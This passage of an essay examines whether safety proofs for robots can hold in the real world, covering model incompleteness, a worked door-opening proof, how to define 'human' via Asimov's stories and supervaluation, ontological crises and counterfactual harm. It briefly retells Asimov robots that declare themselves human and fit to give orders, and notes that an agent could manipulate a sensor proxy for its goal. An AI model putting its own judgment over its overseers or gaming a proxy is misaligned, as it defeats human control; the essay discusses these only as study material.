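Ladkin also answers Smith's worry that nobody can prove much about human behaviour by proposing a conditional guarantee that the system does what it should if the operator does what the manual requires. Engineers have written parts of the Airbus A320 flight crew manual as a formal specification. Ladkin accepts that ensuring the crew follow the manual is harder.

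Ladkin is right that an incomplete statement can be true. But a robot's world model usually contains both kinds of abstraction. "The person is more than two metres away" is like the count of oranges. The equation for how the robot slows down is more like the scale model, because it is accurate only if nothing important besides the brakes acts on the robot. Ladkin allows that Smith's doubts may be appropriate for models like the second, such as one of how a patient absorbs a drug.

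The gap between model and world is no longer very controversial among engineers. A member of a system safety mailing list welcomed a paper for admitting that this gap is a possible weak link in all formal verification. Thomas (2022) responded in *A realistic view of formal verification* by asking which researchers disagreed.

### Preconditions that nobody can list

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, ran into a related problem when he tried to write down common sense as logical axioms. In "Circumscription" (1980), he considers using a rowing boat to cross a river. The boat must not leak, and it needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. One can always add more conditions, and McCarthy called this the qualification problem. Another well-known example is a car that fails to start because somebody has pushed a potato into its exhaust pipe.

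This is a problem for proofs because in classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Suppose that the following is an axiom:

if Boat and Oars and not Leaking, then Crosses

If the three conditions hold, the axiom implies "Crosses" no matter what else is true, even if someone has chained the boat to the bank. So the axiom is false unless the list of conditions is complete.

McCarthy's solution was to let the computer jump to conclusions. The rule becomes "the boat gets people across unless something prevents it", and the computer assumes that the only obstacles are those implied by the facts it has. If it later learns about the chain, it withdraws the conclusion. This is a sensible way to plan a trip, but McCarthy treated the results as conjectures. A robot that reasoned this way would conclude that its brakes work unless it had information to the contrary.

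The guard example avoids the problem differently. Assumption W4 was that the blade stops within 150 ms once the power is off and the brake is on. Nobody could list everything that might prevent this, such as oil on the brake pads or a cracked spring. W4 doesn't require a list because it only sets a limit on the stopping time, which a technician can measure every month. Oil or a cracked spring could still make W4 false, but the proof doesn't have to mention them.

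Designers can also choose a fallback that has few preconditions. Many industrial brakes use a spring to press the pads together and electric power to hold them apart. If the power fails, the machine stops, so the fallback does not require a working power supply.

### Building the object to fit the model

With a brake like this, the engineer changes the machine so that a simple model of it becomes true. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a general argument from this idea in "Fundamental Limits of Cyber-Physical Systems Modeling" (2016). He points out that scientists judge a model by how well it fits the thing it describes, whereas engineers judge the thing by how well it fits the model. If a planet departs from an astronomer's model, the model is wrong, but a chip that departs from its circuit design is faulty, and the manufacturer throws it away.

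Computer chips show how reliably a physical object can be made to match an incomplete description. The designer's model contains only ones and zeros that change when a clock ticks. It is a very crude description of silicon, because it leaves out the continuously varying currents in real transistors and the way heat changes their behavior. Yet manufacturers have learned to make silicon that conforms to the model billions of times a second for years.

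Lee also describes limits that more careful manufacturing cannot remove. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting state grows until the prediction is useless. Computers cannot represent continuous quantities exactly. No family of deterministic models that combines smooth motion with sudden events covers every case. For example, suppose that two balls strike a heavier third ball from opposite sides at the same moment. If one calculates the collisions one after the other, the result depends on the order, and the model gives no reason to prefer either.

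These limits mainly make it hard to predict exactly what a system will do. A safety proof doesn't need an exact prediction, because it only has to rule out certain outcomes. In the three-ball example, a verifier can use a model that includes both results and prove that each is safe.

Engineers can build a motor or a door to meet the assumptions in a safety proof, but they can't design people, so the proof's assumptions about human movement have to match how people actually move.

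Even a manufactured object fits its model only in the respects that somebody thought to specify. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that fixes its temperature, power use, cost and volume. A supplier could meet those terms and still deliver something useless, such as a cold plastic bag or a cabinet that flings things across the room when opened. The buyer would say this was obviously not what the contract meant, but a proof checker can't use common sense to fill in what the specification leaves out.

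### Whether physics already has the complete description

One objection is that physics already provides a complete description. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs work on systems of symbols, not on the world, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe AI systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in the comments that we do completely know the laws that govern everyday matter.

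Omohundro cited a paper by the physicist Sean Carroll, "The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes". The theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. Carroll claims that it accounts for everything in ordinary experience, but not for places such as black holes and the early universe, or for energies above about 100 billion electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so a robot in a kitchen stays far inside these limits.

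Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Dickson published the post, offered to bet against this at high odds and suggested cosmic rays as an everyday exception. Omohundro replied that most cosmic rays have energies of a million to a billion electronvolts, well below the limit, and that an adversary would find it extremely hard to produce the rare ones that exceed it.

Habryka's main objection was about getting from the fundamental laws to things people can see. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and he knows of no general method for deriving these from the level below. In practice, he argued, engineers mostly rely on measurements at the higher level. He gave the example of a highly educated person who knows quantum field theory but has never seen water freeze. Habryka thinks this person would have no idea how water freezes under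 pressure, and certainly wouldn't predict a form such as ice VII, one of more than twenty known crystalline forms of ice.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, agreed with Omohundro on a narrower claim. He expects that a computer of unlimited power, simulating water from the Standard Model alone with no adjustable numbers, would give the correct freezing point. To support this, he traced the steps from quarks to nuclei to atoms and molecules. The theory of how electrons, nuclei and light interact has passed extraordinarily precise tests, and he argued that the tests would have revealed any new force strong enough to affect a glass of water. But he conceded that direct calculations from quarks can handle only about two protons or neutrons, while an oxygen nucleus has sixteen. He also said he probably agreed with Habryka about formal verification.

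Research on water partly supports each of them. According to Chemistry World's *Machine learning shows how van der Waals forces help explain watery wonders*, calculations from first principles took too much computing power to follow water for more than a few picoseconds, and chemists needed periods a thousand times longer. Researchers used machine learning to simulate these longer periods and calculate the freezing point from first principles, which supports Byrnes. But they also found that van der Waals forces, which are weak attractions between molecules, help explain why ice floats. Someone who left these forces out as negligible could wrongly predict that ice sinks.

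Scientists squeezed water between diamonds to a pressure at which ice VI is the most stable form (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Classical theory predicts that water will settle into that form, but the sample turned into a previously unknown one, ice XXI, and then into ice VII. A simulation has predicted two further forms of ice that nobody has found yet.

Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, he hasn't shown that anyone can completely describe an object. Laws determine what follows from a given state, but someone still has to find out what state the object is in. According to Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water*, water without dust or other impurities can stay liquid tens of degrees below 0 °C, because ice crystals need something to form on. So whether a particular puddle is frozen at −5 °C depends on the dirt in it as well as on the laws. Carroll's theory also has no term for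 "puddle" or "cup". To apply it to a cup, someone has to decide which arrangements of particles count as cups, which raises Waismann's problem again.

A delivery robot might still be safe on that puddle without any of this knowledge. If its designer assumes that the brakes never grip better than on wet ice, the robot keeps enough distance to stop whether or not the puddle is frozen.

### From "incomplete" to "unprovable"

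It is easy to slide from the claim that every description of a real thing is incomplete to the claim that nobody can prove anything about a real thing. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Every model of a physical object leaves out some truths about it.
2. Proving that an object is safe requires a model that leaves out nothing.
3. So nobody can prove that a physical object is safe.

Waismann and Smith give good reasons to accept the first premise, but the second is false. A safety theorem typically has the form

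for every x: if M(x), then Safe(x)

where M(x) means that x behaves in one of the ways the model allows. The theorem applies to any object of which M is true, whatever else is true of it. This is why a sound over-approximation is enough, and why a model can be both very incomplete and perfectly adequate.

A model can safely leave a quantity open, because the proof then covers every value of that quantity, but leaving out an influence is not safe, because it usually means assuming the influence is absent, so the proof covers fewer objects. For example, Omohundro points out that one can know the limits of a weight bouncing on a spring without simulating it. The sum of its energy of motion and the energy stored in the spring stays constant, which limits its speed for all time. The proof holds for any starting position. But it also relies on an unstated assumption that nothing except the spring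 pushes the weight, so the limit no longer holds if a child keeps tapping the weight.

A limit on effects is therefore safer than a list of causes. The speed limit in the guard example covers hands that someone else has knocked as well as hands moved on purpose, as long as the limit holds.

The original argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that the model's coverage of everything dangerous is an empirical claim that no proof inside the model can establish. For example, two radar stations could have the same software, specification and proof, with one on a planet that has a moon and the other on a planet without one. The proof assumes that only missiles return a certain kind of echo. This is true on the moonless planet but false on the other, where the moon returns the same kind of echo. Because the proof is identical in both cases, nobody could tell from it which planet a station was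 on.

An engineer can sometimes derive such an assumption from others, for example by calculating a door's weight from its dimensions and the density of oak. But then someone has to measure the door and check that it is oak, and perhaps that it has no steel core. Such derivations always end in a claim that someone has to check by examining the physical world.

Writing the assumptions down makes them easier to check. Smith doubts that a proof would have revealed the moon, but agrees that trying to construct one often exposes errors, because it forces people to state their model explicitly. An astronomer could have rejected the assumption that "only missiles return echoes like this" if someone had written it down.

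### A robot opens a door

Suppose that a hospital robot pushes open a hinged door, and there may be people on the far side. A sensor above the door sends a signal when someone is near. The engineer wants to prove that the door's outer edge then comes to rest within 20 cm. The world model, with invented figures, is as follows:

- The door is a flat, rigid panel, 90 cm wide, that turns about a fixed vertical line. It weighs at most 40 kg, spread evenly.
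- Its outer edge moves at no more than 0.9 metres per second.
- The robot holds a handle 80 cm from the hinges. It begins to brake within 0.1 seconds of the signal and pulls back with a force of at least 60 newtons.
- Nothing else acts on the door.

The door's edge travels up to 9 cm before the robot brakes. The moving door carries at most 5.4 joules. A force of 60 newtons at the handle absorbs that over 9 cm, while the edge moves about 10 cm. So the edge stops within about 19 cm, and the proof succeeds.

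The model leaves out almost everything about the door. Some of these omissions make no difference, while others are disastrous:

| What the model leaves out | What happens with the real door | Does the edge stop within 20 cm? |
|---|---|---|
| Its colour, its grain and the sign on it | They don't affect its motion. | Yes |
| Its exact weight, which is 25 kg | It stops in about 15 cm. | Yes |
| Friction in the hinges | It stops slightly sooner. | Yes |
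| A 20 kg child hanging from the handle | It stops in about 31 cm. | No |
| A wind of 10 metres per second blowing it open | The robot is not strong enough to slow it down. | No |
| The gap beside the hinges | A finger can get caught there. | Yes, but the finger is still in danger |

Leaving out friction is harmless only because of what the engineer is trying to prove. A proof that the robot can always open the door would need an upper limit on friction, since a door swollen by damp weather may stick.

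The proof fails in wind because it rests on the assumption that nothing else acts on the door. The engineer can replace this with a weaker assumption, that all other forces together push on the handle with at most 20 newtons. That leaves 40 newtons for braking, so the edge needs a longer distance to stop, about 24 cm. The proof then covers draughts, sagging hinges and causes nobody has thought of, provided their combined push stays within this limit. A strong wind would still exceed it.

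Open texture can cause trouble here too. A carpenter may have lifted the door off its hinges and left it standing in the frame. It looks like any other closed door, and most people would still call it one. If the robot pushes it, the door falls on whoever is behind it.

The gap beside the hinges is harder to deal with, because neither the model nor the statement to be proved includes it. On many real doors, this gap widens as the door opens and closes as it shuts. The model has only a line there, with no room for a finger, so no run of the model includes a crushed finger. If the robot pulls the door shut with 60 newtons at the handle, the force on a finger 2 cm from the hinges is about 2,400 newtons, and the theorem about the outer edge is still true.

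Smith suggests that feedback can help with such gaps between model and world. His example is an industrial robot that reaches for a part on a conveyor belt and uses cameras or force sensors to check whether its model was right. The hospital robot could likewise begin with a slow push and compare the door's motion with the model. This would reveal a strong wind or a door much too heavy before the door moves fast enough to hurt anyone. It would help much less with the finger. A finger 2 cm from the hinges that resists with 100 newtons adds only 2.5 newtons at the handle, which the robot could easily mistake for a stiff hinge.

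## What counts as a human being

The formula for a robot that never harms a human covers only things that satisfy the predicate Human(x), so somebody has to decide which things those are. The light curtain on the cutting machine doesn't require that decision, because it stops the blade for anything that breaks a beam. Many other robots can't stop for everything, because their work requires them to grip, cut or crush some of the things around them.

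The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov explored the difficulty in his robot stories. He and his editor, John W. Campbell, drew up the Three Laws of Robotics in 1940, and the First Law begins "A robot may not injure a human being". In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria have told their robots that only someone with a Solarian accent is human. According to Fandom's plot summary, a robot that runs an estate refuses to recognise a visitor named D.G. as a human being and attacks him. Under the robot's definition, the attack breaks no law. A proof that the robot never injures anything that satisfies Human(x) could be valid and still not protect D.G.

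Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as thought experiments in engineering. He points out that a designer could describe human beings to a robot by skin colour, height or accent, and so change whom it protects without rewriting the Laws. Two robots in *Robots and Empire* see this danger and decide that "human" has to mean every member of the species *Homo sapiens*. That definition also fails in a later novel, *Foundation and Earth*, where the Solarians have altered their own genes so much that they are a separate species, and a robot using the definition would not protect them.

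In "... That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), the definition of a human being becomes too broad. A manufacturer wants robots that can tell whose orders deserve obedience. Two of them, George Nine and George Ten, learn to judge people by mind, character and knowledge and to ignore differences of body. Since this standard does not exclude metal bodies, they conclude that they are human themselves, and better qualified to give orders than anyone else.

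Clarke concludes from the stories that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The stories don't support so broad a conclusion, because Asimov needed the Laws to fail in interesting ways and said he was relieved that they were ambiguous enough to keep supplying plots. One detail of the George story even suggests the opposite. The Georges advise the company to build robotic birds and insects, which would do so little that they would not need the Laws.

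The stories mix three difficulties that need different treatment. First, some things, such as embryos, are borderline cases of a human being. Second, even when someone is clearly human, it can be unclear whether something, such as her artificial leg, is part of her. Third, something may turn up that nobody considered when writing the definition.

### Borderline cases at the start and end of life

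The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates relative borderline cases, which further inquiry could settle, from absolute ones, which no inquiry could settle. A shape under a blanket is a relative borderline case for a robot, which could lift the blanket or listen for breathing. The encyclopedia's examples of absolute cases include when a fertilised egg develops into a person. Better sensors would not help a robot decide this, because the word "person" has no rule that would settle it, even for someone who knew everything about the egg's chemistry.

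Vague words also give rise to the sorites paradox. A one-day-old baby is a child, and it seems that anyone who is a child on one day is still a child on the next. Repeating this step 36,499 times leads to the conclusion that a hundred-year-old man is a child. Similar steps extend the term "human being" from a newborn baby back, one second at a time, to a fertilised egg, or from a living patient forward to a skeleton.

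A program that returns "human" or "not human" has to draw a line somewhere in a gradual series of cases. The programmer can choose where, but the choice replaces the ordinary meaning of "human" with a new one that is only close to it. Defining "child" as "under eighteen" does the same to the ordinary meaning of "child". Adding a third answer, "borderline", doesn't remove the problem. Borderline cases have no exact boundaries either, just as twilight has no exact beginning, so the program would have two arbitrary lines instead of one.

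Only some borderline cases matter to a robot. In human evolution, every child belonged to the same species as its parents, yet our distant ancestors were not human. No robot will ever meet the ancestors in between, but a hospital robot may meet a patient whose heart is beating and whose brain has stopped working. In *The Laws Of Robotics*, a podcast episode with the robot philosopher Sean Welsh, Bartneck (2021) raises such patients and the start of life as reasons why the First Law is harder to apply than it looks. Welsh would leave decisions about abortion and euthanasia to people, who usually have a day or two to think. That is good advice for those decisions, but a robot that cleans the ward still needs some instruction about such patients.

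### Where a person's body ends

Unger (1980), in *The problem of the many*, raised a puzzle about the edges of ordinary things. The philosopher David Lewis later explained it with a cloud. A cloud is a swarm of droplets that thins out gradually, so many slightly different collections of droplets could equally well be the cloud. If they all count, there are many clouds where we see one, and if none of them counts, there is no cloud.

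People shed skin, so the puzzle applies to them as well. Suppose thirty flakes are coming loose from someone's arm. Including or leaving out each flake gives about a billion collections of cells that are equally good candidates for being that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, Unger's original solution was that clouds do not exist, and the same reasoning implies that people do not exist either. If he were right, every robot would satisfy the formula, because nothing would satisfy the condition "if Human(h)". *Too Many Cats* (Jones 2010) attributes to Unger the alternative conclusion that wherever there seems to be one person, there are really many millions.

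Neither conclusion has many supporters, but a safety engineer can work without a better one. All billion candidates lie within a millimetre or so of each other, so a robot that stays ten centimetres away from the outermost flake stays away from all of them. The puzzle would matter more for a specification that counts people, such as a rule that a lift may carry no more than eight. Lewis suggests that in everyday life we count things as one if they are almost identical, which gives the right number of passengers.

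Sometimes the candidates differ much more. In Lewis's example, it is unclear whether "Fred's house" includes the attached garage, and the two candidates differ in size and warmth. A similar question arises for a woman in a wheelchair. If the robot protects only her body, it may push the frame of the chair and tip her out without touching her. Clothing raises the question too. A robot that keeps ten centimetres from a man's skin can still catch a scarf that hangs twenty centimetres from his body and pull him in.

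A robot that only has to keep its distance can use the broadest definition of a person, which includes everything she is wearing, holding or sitting in. This definition doesn't work if the robot has to push the wheelchair or take the coat to the laundry, because the robot must then handle as an object something the definition counts as part of a person. The designer could count the coat as part of a person only when someone is wearing it, but then the robot has to detect whether someone is.

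Mena observes in *The Sorites Meets the Many* that a predicate can be indeterminate in two ways at once, and gives "is a mountain" as an example. "Human" is another, since people disagree about whether a fetus is a human being yet and whether it is part of the mother's body. A robot that keeps well away from pregnant women doesn't need an answer to either question.

### Cases nobody had in mind

Any definition of "human" also has open texture, so cases may arise that it leaves undecided. A World Economic Forum (2017) article describes a case that Asimov did not plan for. Surgeons might one day use "robots" made of DNA and proteins to correct gene disorders. To take orders through DNA signals, these devices would have to become an integral part of the patient. A law against robots injuring humans is written as if nothing could be both a robot and part of a human.

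Clarke thinks ordinary medicine is blurring the same boundary. Pacemakers and dialysis machines already do the work of organs, and artificial lungs may follow. He thinks Asimov makes a tenable case in his novella "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) that people who replace their organs with machines will eventually have to accept robots as human. This is another sorites argument, in which the steps are replaced body parts instead of days.

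Personal identity causes trouble more rarely. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. "The same person" could mean whoever has the same body or whoever has the same memories, and we have never had to choose because the two have always gone together. A robot that has to avoid hitting the man in the cobbler's bed can ignore the question, since he is a person either way. In two of the films that Bartneck and Welsh discuss, a dying man's memories are copied into a computer. A robot asked to switch off such a computer could not ignore the question.

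### Four ways to write the predicate

One option is a biological criterion. "Has living cells with human DNA" is too broad, because it is true of a blood sample and of HeLa cells, which laboratories have grown since 1951 from Henrietta Lacks's tumour. "Is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens*" excludes the blood sample but includes a frozen embryo. It also leaves the brain-dead patient in doubt, because biologists and doctors disagree about whether a brain-dead body on a ventilator still functions as an organism. Robots also can't test for species membership as they drive past. They would have to use a measurable stand-in such as body heat, which dogs also give off and which a sensor may miss in a person wearing an insulated jacket.

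A designer might use legal status instead, because legislators have already drawn many of the lines that philosophers find arbitrary. Since 2002, American federal law has defined "human being" to include every infant of the species who is born alive. An infant counts as born alive if, after completely leaving the mother's body, it shows a heartbeat, breathing, a pulsing umbilical cord or a definite voluntary movement. Most American states treat people as dead if their circulation and breathing have stopped irreversibly, or if their entire brain has. One advantage of such rules is that a public body chose them and can be held accountable for them.

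But legal definitions of a human being vary with place and purpose. Doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, brain-dead in 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where doctors may not use the brain criterion if it conflicts with the patient's religious beliefs, and she was legally alive there until 2018. A robot that used the legal definition would have stopped protecting her in California and started again in New Jersey. In 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos were children under the state's wrongful-death law, which is about who can sue. German civil law gives people legal capacity from the completion of birth, while German criminal law protects them against homicide from the start of labour. A law can also be as bad as the Solarian rule. In one story Clarke discusses, a man suggests that some laws may be unjust, and the robot replies that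 an unjust law is a contradiction in terms.

Engineers who build real robots mostly use a learned classifier. They train a neural network on many images in which people have marked the human beings, until it can mark them in new images. The network learns from the labellers' decisions, not from a written definition, and those decisions may be inconsistent about statues and faces on posters. If all the training images came from Solaria, the network could learn something like the Solarian rule without anybody intending it. Classifiers also miss some people whom any passer-by would recognise as human. A proof that uses a classifier covers whatever the classifier marks as human, which may not match the people in front of the robot.

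The last option is a cautious rule that has the robot protect anything that might be human. The table compares all four options on a few cases.

| | Living cells with human DNA | American law | Classifier trained on street scenes | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult asleep on the ground | human | human | may miss someone lying down | protected |
| Frozen embryo | human | depends on the state and the statute | not human | protected |
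| Brain-dead patient on a ventilator | human | dead, with exceptions in New Jersey | may count as human | protected |
| Blood sample | human | not human | not human | not protected |
| Shop mannequin | not human | not human | probably human | protected until the robot can tell what it is |

The cautious rule gives the least objectionable answers, but it needs a definition of "might be human" that includes the embryo and excludes the blood.

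### How supervaluation yields the cautious rule

Supervaluation is a method of reasoning with vague words without first making them precise. Bas van Fraassen introduced it in 1966 to deal with a different problem in logic, and Kit Fine applied it to vagueness in 1975. The idea is to consider every acceptable way of drawing a sharp line, called a precisification. A precisification is acceptable if it gets the clear cases right. Here are two for "human":

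- H1 counts an organism as human from fertilisation until its heart and breathing stop for good.
- H2 counts it as human from birth until its brain stops for good.

A statement is super-true if it is true on every acceptable precisification, or way of making the word precise, and super-false if it is false on all of them. "This sleeping man is human" is super-true. "This blood sample is human" is super-false, because no competent speaker calls a blood sample a human being. That rules out "has living cells with human DNA" as an acceptable precisification. "This frozen embryo is human" is true on H1 and false on H2, so it is neither super-true nor super-false. But "this embryo is either human or not human" is super-true, since every precisification classifies the embryo as one or the other.

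The method also explains what goes wrong in the sorites paradox. Every precisification of "child" gives childhood a last day, so it is super-true that some day is the last. But it is not super-true of any particular day, because the last day differs between precisifications. We can therefore reject the claim that anyone who is a child one day is still a child the next, without being able to name the day on which it fails.

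Now apply this to the safety requirement. For each precisification Hi there is a precise version of it:

for every time t and every x: if Hi(x), then not Harms(robot, x, t)

The requirement is super-true only if all these versions are true. Suppose that they are, and that some object satisfies at least one of the precisifications. The version for that precisification then protects the object. So all the versions together are equivalent to a single formula:

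for every time t and every x: if H1(x) or H2(x) or ..., then not Harms(robot, x, t)

A designer who wants the robot to be safe however people settle the meaning of "human" has to follow the cautious rule and protect everything that counts as human on any acceptable reading. In verification terms, this rule is a sound over-approximation of the concept, just as assuming that hands can move at any speed up to 2 metres per second is a sound over-approximation of how they move.

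Caution sometimes requires a narrower reading of "human". If a specification requires the robot to take orders only from humans, it is super-true only if whoever gives the orders is human on every precisification. A careful robot would therefore protect more things than it obeys. The Georges used the same broad definition of "human" for both purposes, so counting themselves as human also put them in charge.

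Weatherson (2003), in *Many Many Problems*, lists four serious objections to supervaluation as a solution to Unger's puzzle. Three of them concern reports of what people said, beliefs about single objects, and names, none of which appears in the safety requirement. The other, from McKinnon's *Supervaluations and the problem of the many* (2002), is more relevant. McKinnon argues that supervaluation does not solve the puzzle, and Weatherson describes his complaint as being that we have no plausible theory of when a precisification is acceptable. If a designer accepted only "speaks with a Solarian accent", the robot would count only people with that accent as human, as the Solarian robots do.

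Without such a theory, a designer cannot determine exactly which precise definitions of "human being" are acceptable, but safety only requires a set that includes all of them. If it is unclear whether a definition is acceptable, the designer can include it, and the robot will protect a few more things.

The rule doesn't depend on supervaluation being the right theory of vagueness either. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, names two popular rivals, the epistemic theory and the degree theory, and both lead to much the same program as supervaluation. On the epistemic theory, "human" has a sharp boundary that we cannot know, so we have good reason to protect everything up to the furthest place it could be. On the degree theory, things can be more or less human, and the cautious policy is to protect whatever is human to any degree at all.

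### A delivery robot and a waste compactor

How much the cautious rule restricts a robot depends on the robot's job. A robot that carries parcels along a pavement never needs to touch anything on its way, so it can treat every obstacle as a person, including lamp posts.

Suppose a delivery robot has the same brakes and reaction time as the cart described earlier, drives at 1 metre per second, and passes half a metre from a lamp post. If it treats the post as fixed, it can keep its full speed, because it needs only 0.35 metres to stop. If it treats the post as a person who might step towards it at 1.6 metres per second, it has to slow to about 0.3 metres per second as it passes. This delays it by about six seconds at most, so twenty such posts would delay the parcel by up to about two minutes.

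In return, the designer can leave the definition of "human" out of the specification. The robot doesn't have to find out whether a figure lying on the pavement is a sleeping person, a corpse or a mannequin. The proof covers anything that the sensors register as an obstacle and that moves no faster than the assumed speed, including kinds of beings that nobody has thought of yet.

Caution can be dangerous on a motorway, as it was at Thule. A delivery van that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind. If a van must hit either a person or a bollard, a rule that counts both as people would not favour hitting the bollard.

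The problem is much harder for a waste-compacting robot, which picks up bags and drops them into a press. People sometimes shelter in large bins, so a bag or a heap of rubbish might have someone in it, but if the robot treats every bag as a person, it never compacts anything.

It therefore needs a test that clears some bags for crushing. A weight limit would protect adults, but people have also abandoned newborn babies in rubbish. The smallest babies known to have survived weighed less than 250 grams at birth, so a limit that protected every baby would let the robot crush only very light bags. Scanning for heat, movement or a heartbeat is more promising. A bag with unknown contents is only a relative borderline case, so looking inside can settle it. The company could also have staff fill transparent bags in view of a camera. The proof could then include the domain assumption that nobody is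 inside a bag that passed the camera check.

Even perfect sensors would not settle every borderline case. Hospital waste, for example, may include remains from a miscarriage. A robot could identify the remains exactly, and it would still be unclear whether to treat them as a human being. The hospital has to set a rule for this, and a proof can then show that the robot follows the rule, but no proof can show that the rule is right.

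Let C be the set of things that a robot's task requires it to treat in a way that would injure a human being, and let H* be the set of everything that counts as human on at least one acceptable reading. The robot can do its whole job and obey the cautious rule only if nothing belongs to both sets. For the delivery robot, C is empty, so the condition holds whatever "human" means. For the compactor, C contains every bag it is supposed to crush, so the designer has to show that none of those bags belongs to H* or contains anything that does.

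The vagueness of "human" defeats the guarantee only if the task requires the robot to do things to non-humans that would injure humans. This is true to some degree of most machines that cut or crush, including robotic lawnmowers and combine harvesters. But their designers can often reduce the number of doubtful cases by narrowing the task. A mower that cuts only plants below ten centimetres faces fewer of them than one that clears undergrowth.

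### When the robot's concepts change

So far we have assumed that the robot's concepts never change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology, the set of states and objects in its model of the world. In his example, programmers give an agent the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and they define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to an atom, and its goal would no longer have a definite meaning.

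A definition based on sensor signals would still apply when the model changes, because the signals stay the same. The light curtain uses this kind of definition. But de Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory for goals, because people care about changes in the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

He proposes translating the goal instead. The method takes an old model and a new one, each with a finite number of states, and maps each new state to a probability distribution over the old states. A second map goes in the other direction. A program adjusts both maps so that translating a state, predicting the effect of an action and translating back gives a result as close as possible to predicting directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. The program measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero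 if two distributions agree and grows as they differ.

In his test case, an agent believes its corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. The program ran ten times from random starting points, and its best map matched the new right-hand end to the old one with near certainty, so the translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

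The map was less neat in the middle of the corridor, where it sent the new third position to the old second position with probability 0.503 and to the old third position with probability 0.496. If the goal had been to stand in the old second position, the new third position would have satisfied it to a degree of about one half. The change of model therefore created a borderline case for a concept that previously had none.

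The same could happen to Human(x), with worse consequences. Suppose that a robot's first vision system recognises "person" and "vehicle", and its shield keeps a safe distance from everything marked "person". An update replaces these categories with "pedestrian", "cyclist", "wheelchair user" and "vehicle". If a programmer connects only "pedestrian" to the old rule, the shield no longer protects cyclists or people in wheelchairs.

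A person can repair that mistake because the new categories have names. Repair would be harder if the robot learned its own categories, without labels. De Blanc's method might help here because it uses only the structure of the two models. But he calls it ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also preserves whatever helps to predict the agent's observations, and the categories that help with prediction may not be the ones people want the robot to protect.

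### Whether different learners find the same category

One reply is that such a crisis may be rare for a concept like "human", because any good learner will arrive at the same concept. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out this idea, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, in a 2021 post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He observes that most details of a physical system have no effect far away. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its effect on a distant piston requires little more than its pressure and temperature. Wentworth conjectures that everyday concepts summarise things in this way, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will therefore learn roughly the same ones.

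"Human" is a good candidate for a category that robots would find useful regardless of who designed them. Someone who glimpses a hand can predict that its owner has a face, a heartbeat and probably a name. Hardly anything has half of these features and lacks the rest. A robot that had to predict what happens in a hospital would do badly without a category like this.

The hypothesis has some mathematical support. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that one agent's variables can be translated into the other's under two conditions. Roughly, the variable has to account for all the connections between the parts of what the agents observe, and an agent has to be able to recover it even if some of those parts are missing. "Human" seems to largely meet the second condition,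 since a face or a voice is usually enough to recognize one. Whether it meets the first is less clear, because a person's face and voice are also linked through age and sex.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) reports that among neural networks trained on different data, larger and more capable ones tend to agree more about which things resemble each other. This was true even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text, though their agreement was far from complete. But researchers can make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for people to notice, and the same change often fools a separately trained classifier. So networks can also share features that people do not use.

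These results make it plausible that a retrained robot would still recognise ordinary people as one kind of thing, but they are much less reassuring about the cases that a proof has to cover. Two learners can classify the typical members of a natural category the same way but draw its boundary in different places. Embryos and brain-dead patients lie near the boundary because they have some of the usual features of a human being and lack others. Even if every learner drew the same boundary, it might be the wrong one for safety. For predicting behaviour, for example, it makes sense to group an unconscious patient with inanimate objects.

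## What counts as harm, and what "never" demands

Even if everyone agreed on which beings are human, the formula for a robot that never harms a human would still contain the undefined predicate Harms(robot, h, t). "Injures" is a poor replacement because a surgical robot cuts people open to cure them, and a robot that deletes the only record of a patient's allergy can kill her without touching her.

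Suppose a robot drags an unconscious woman out of a burning room and breaks one of her ribs. Whether it harmed her depends on what we compare the broken rib with, and two groups of researchers have built formal definitions of harm around different comparisons.

### Two definitions and a broken rib

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical account on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action, which the user of the definition must specify. Their definition also requires a causal model, a set of equations that gives the outcome of every available action, including those the robot didn't take.

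Give each outcome a score for how well off the woman is, say 1 if she is unhurt, 0.8 if she has a broken rib and 0 if she dies (invented figures). The harm is the average of

max(0, u* − u)

where u is her actual score and u* is the score she would have had under the default action. The average covers whatever the model leaves uncertain about what would have happened. Cases in which she would have been worse off count as zero here and go into a separate total, the benefit.

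If the default is for the robot to stay outside, she would certainly have died, so the rescue caused no harm and a benefit of 0.8. If the default is a gentler rescue that breaks no bones, the harm is 0.2. If the default is the pull the robot performed, perhaps because a fire service manual prescribes it, the harm is zero whatever happens to her.

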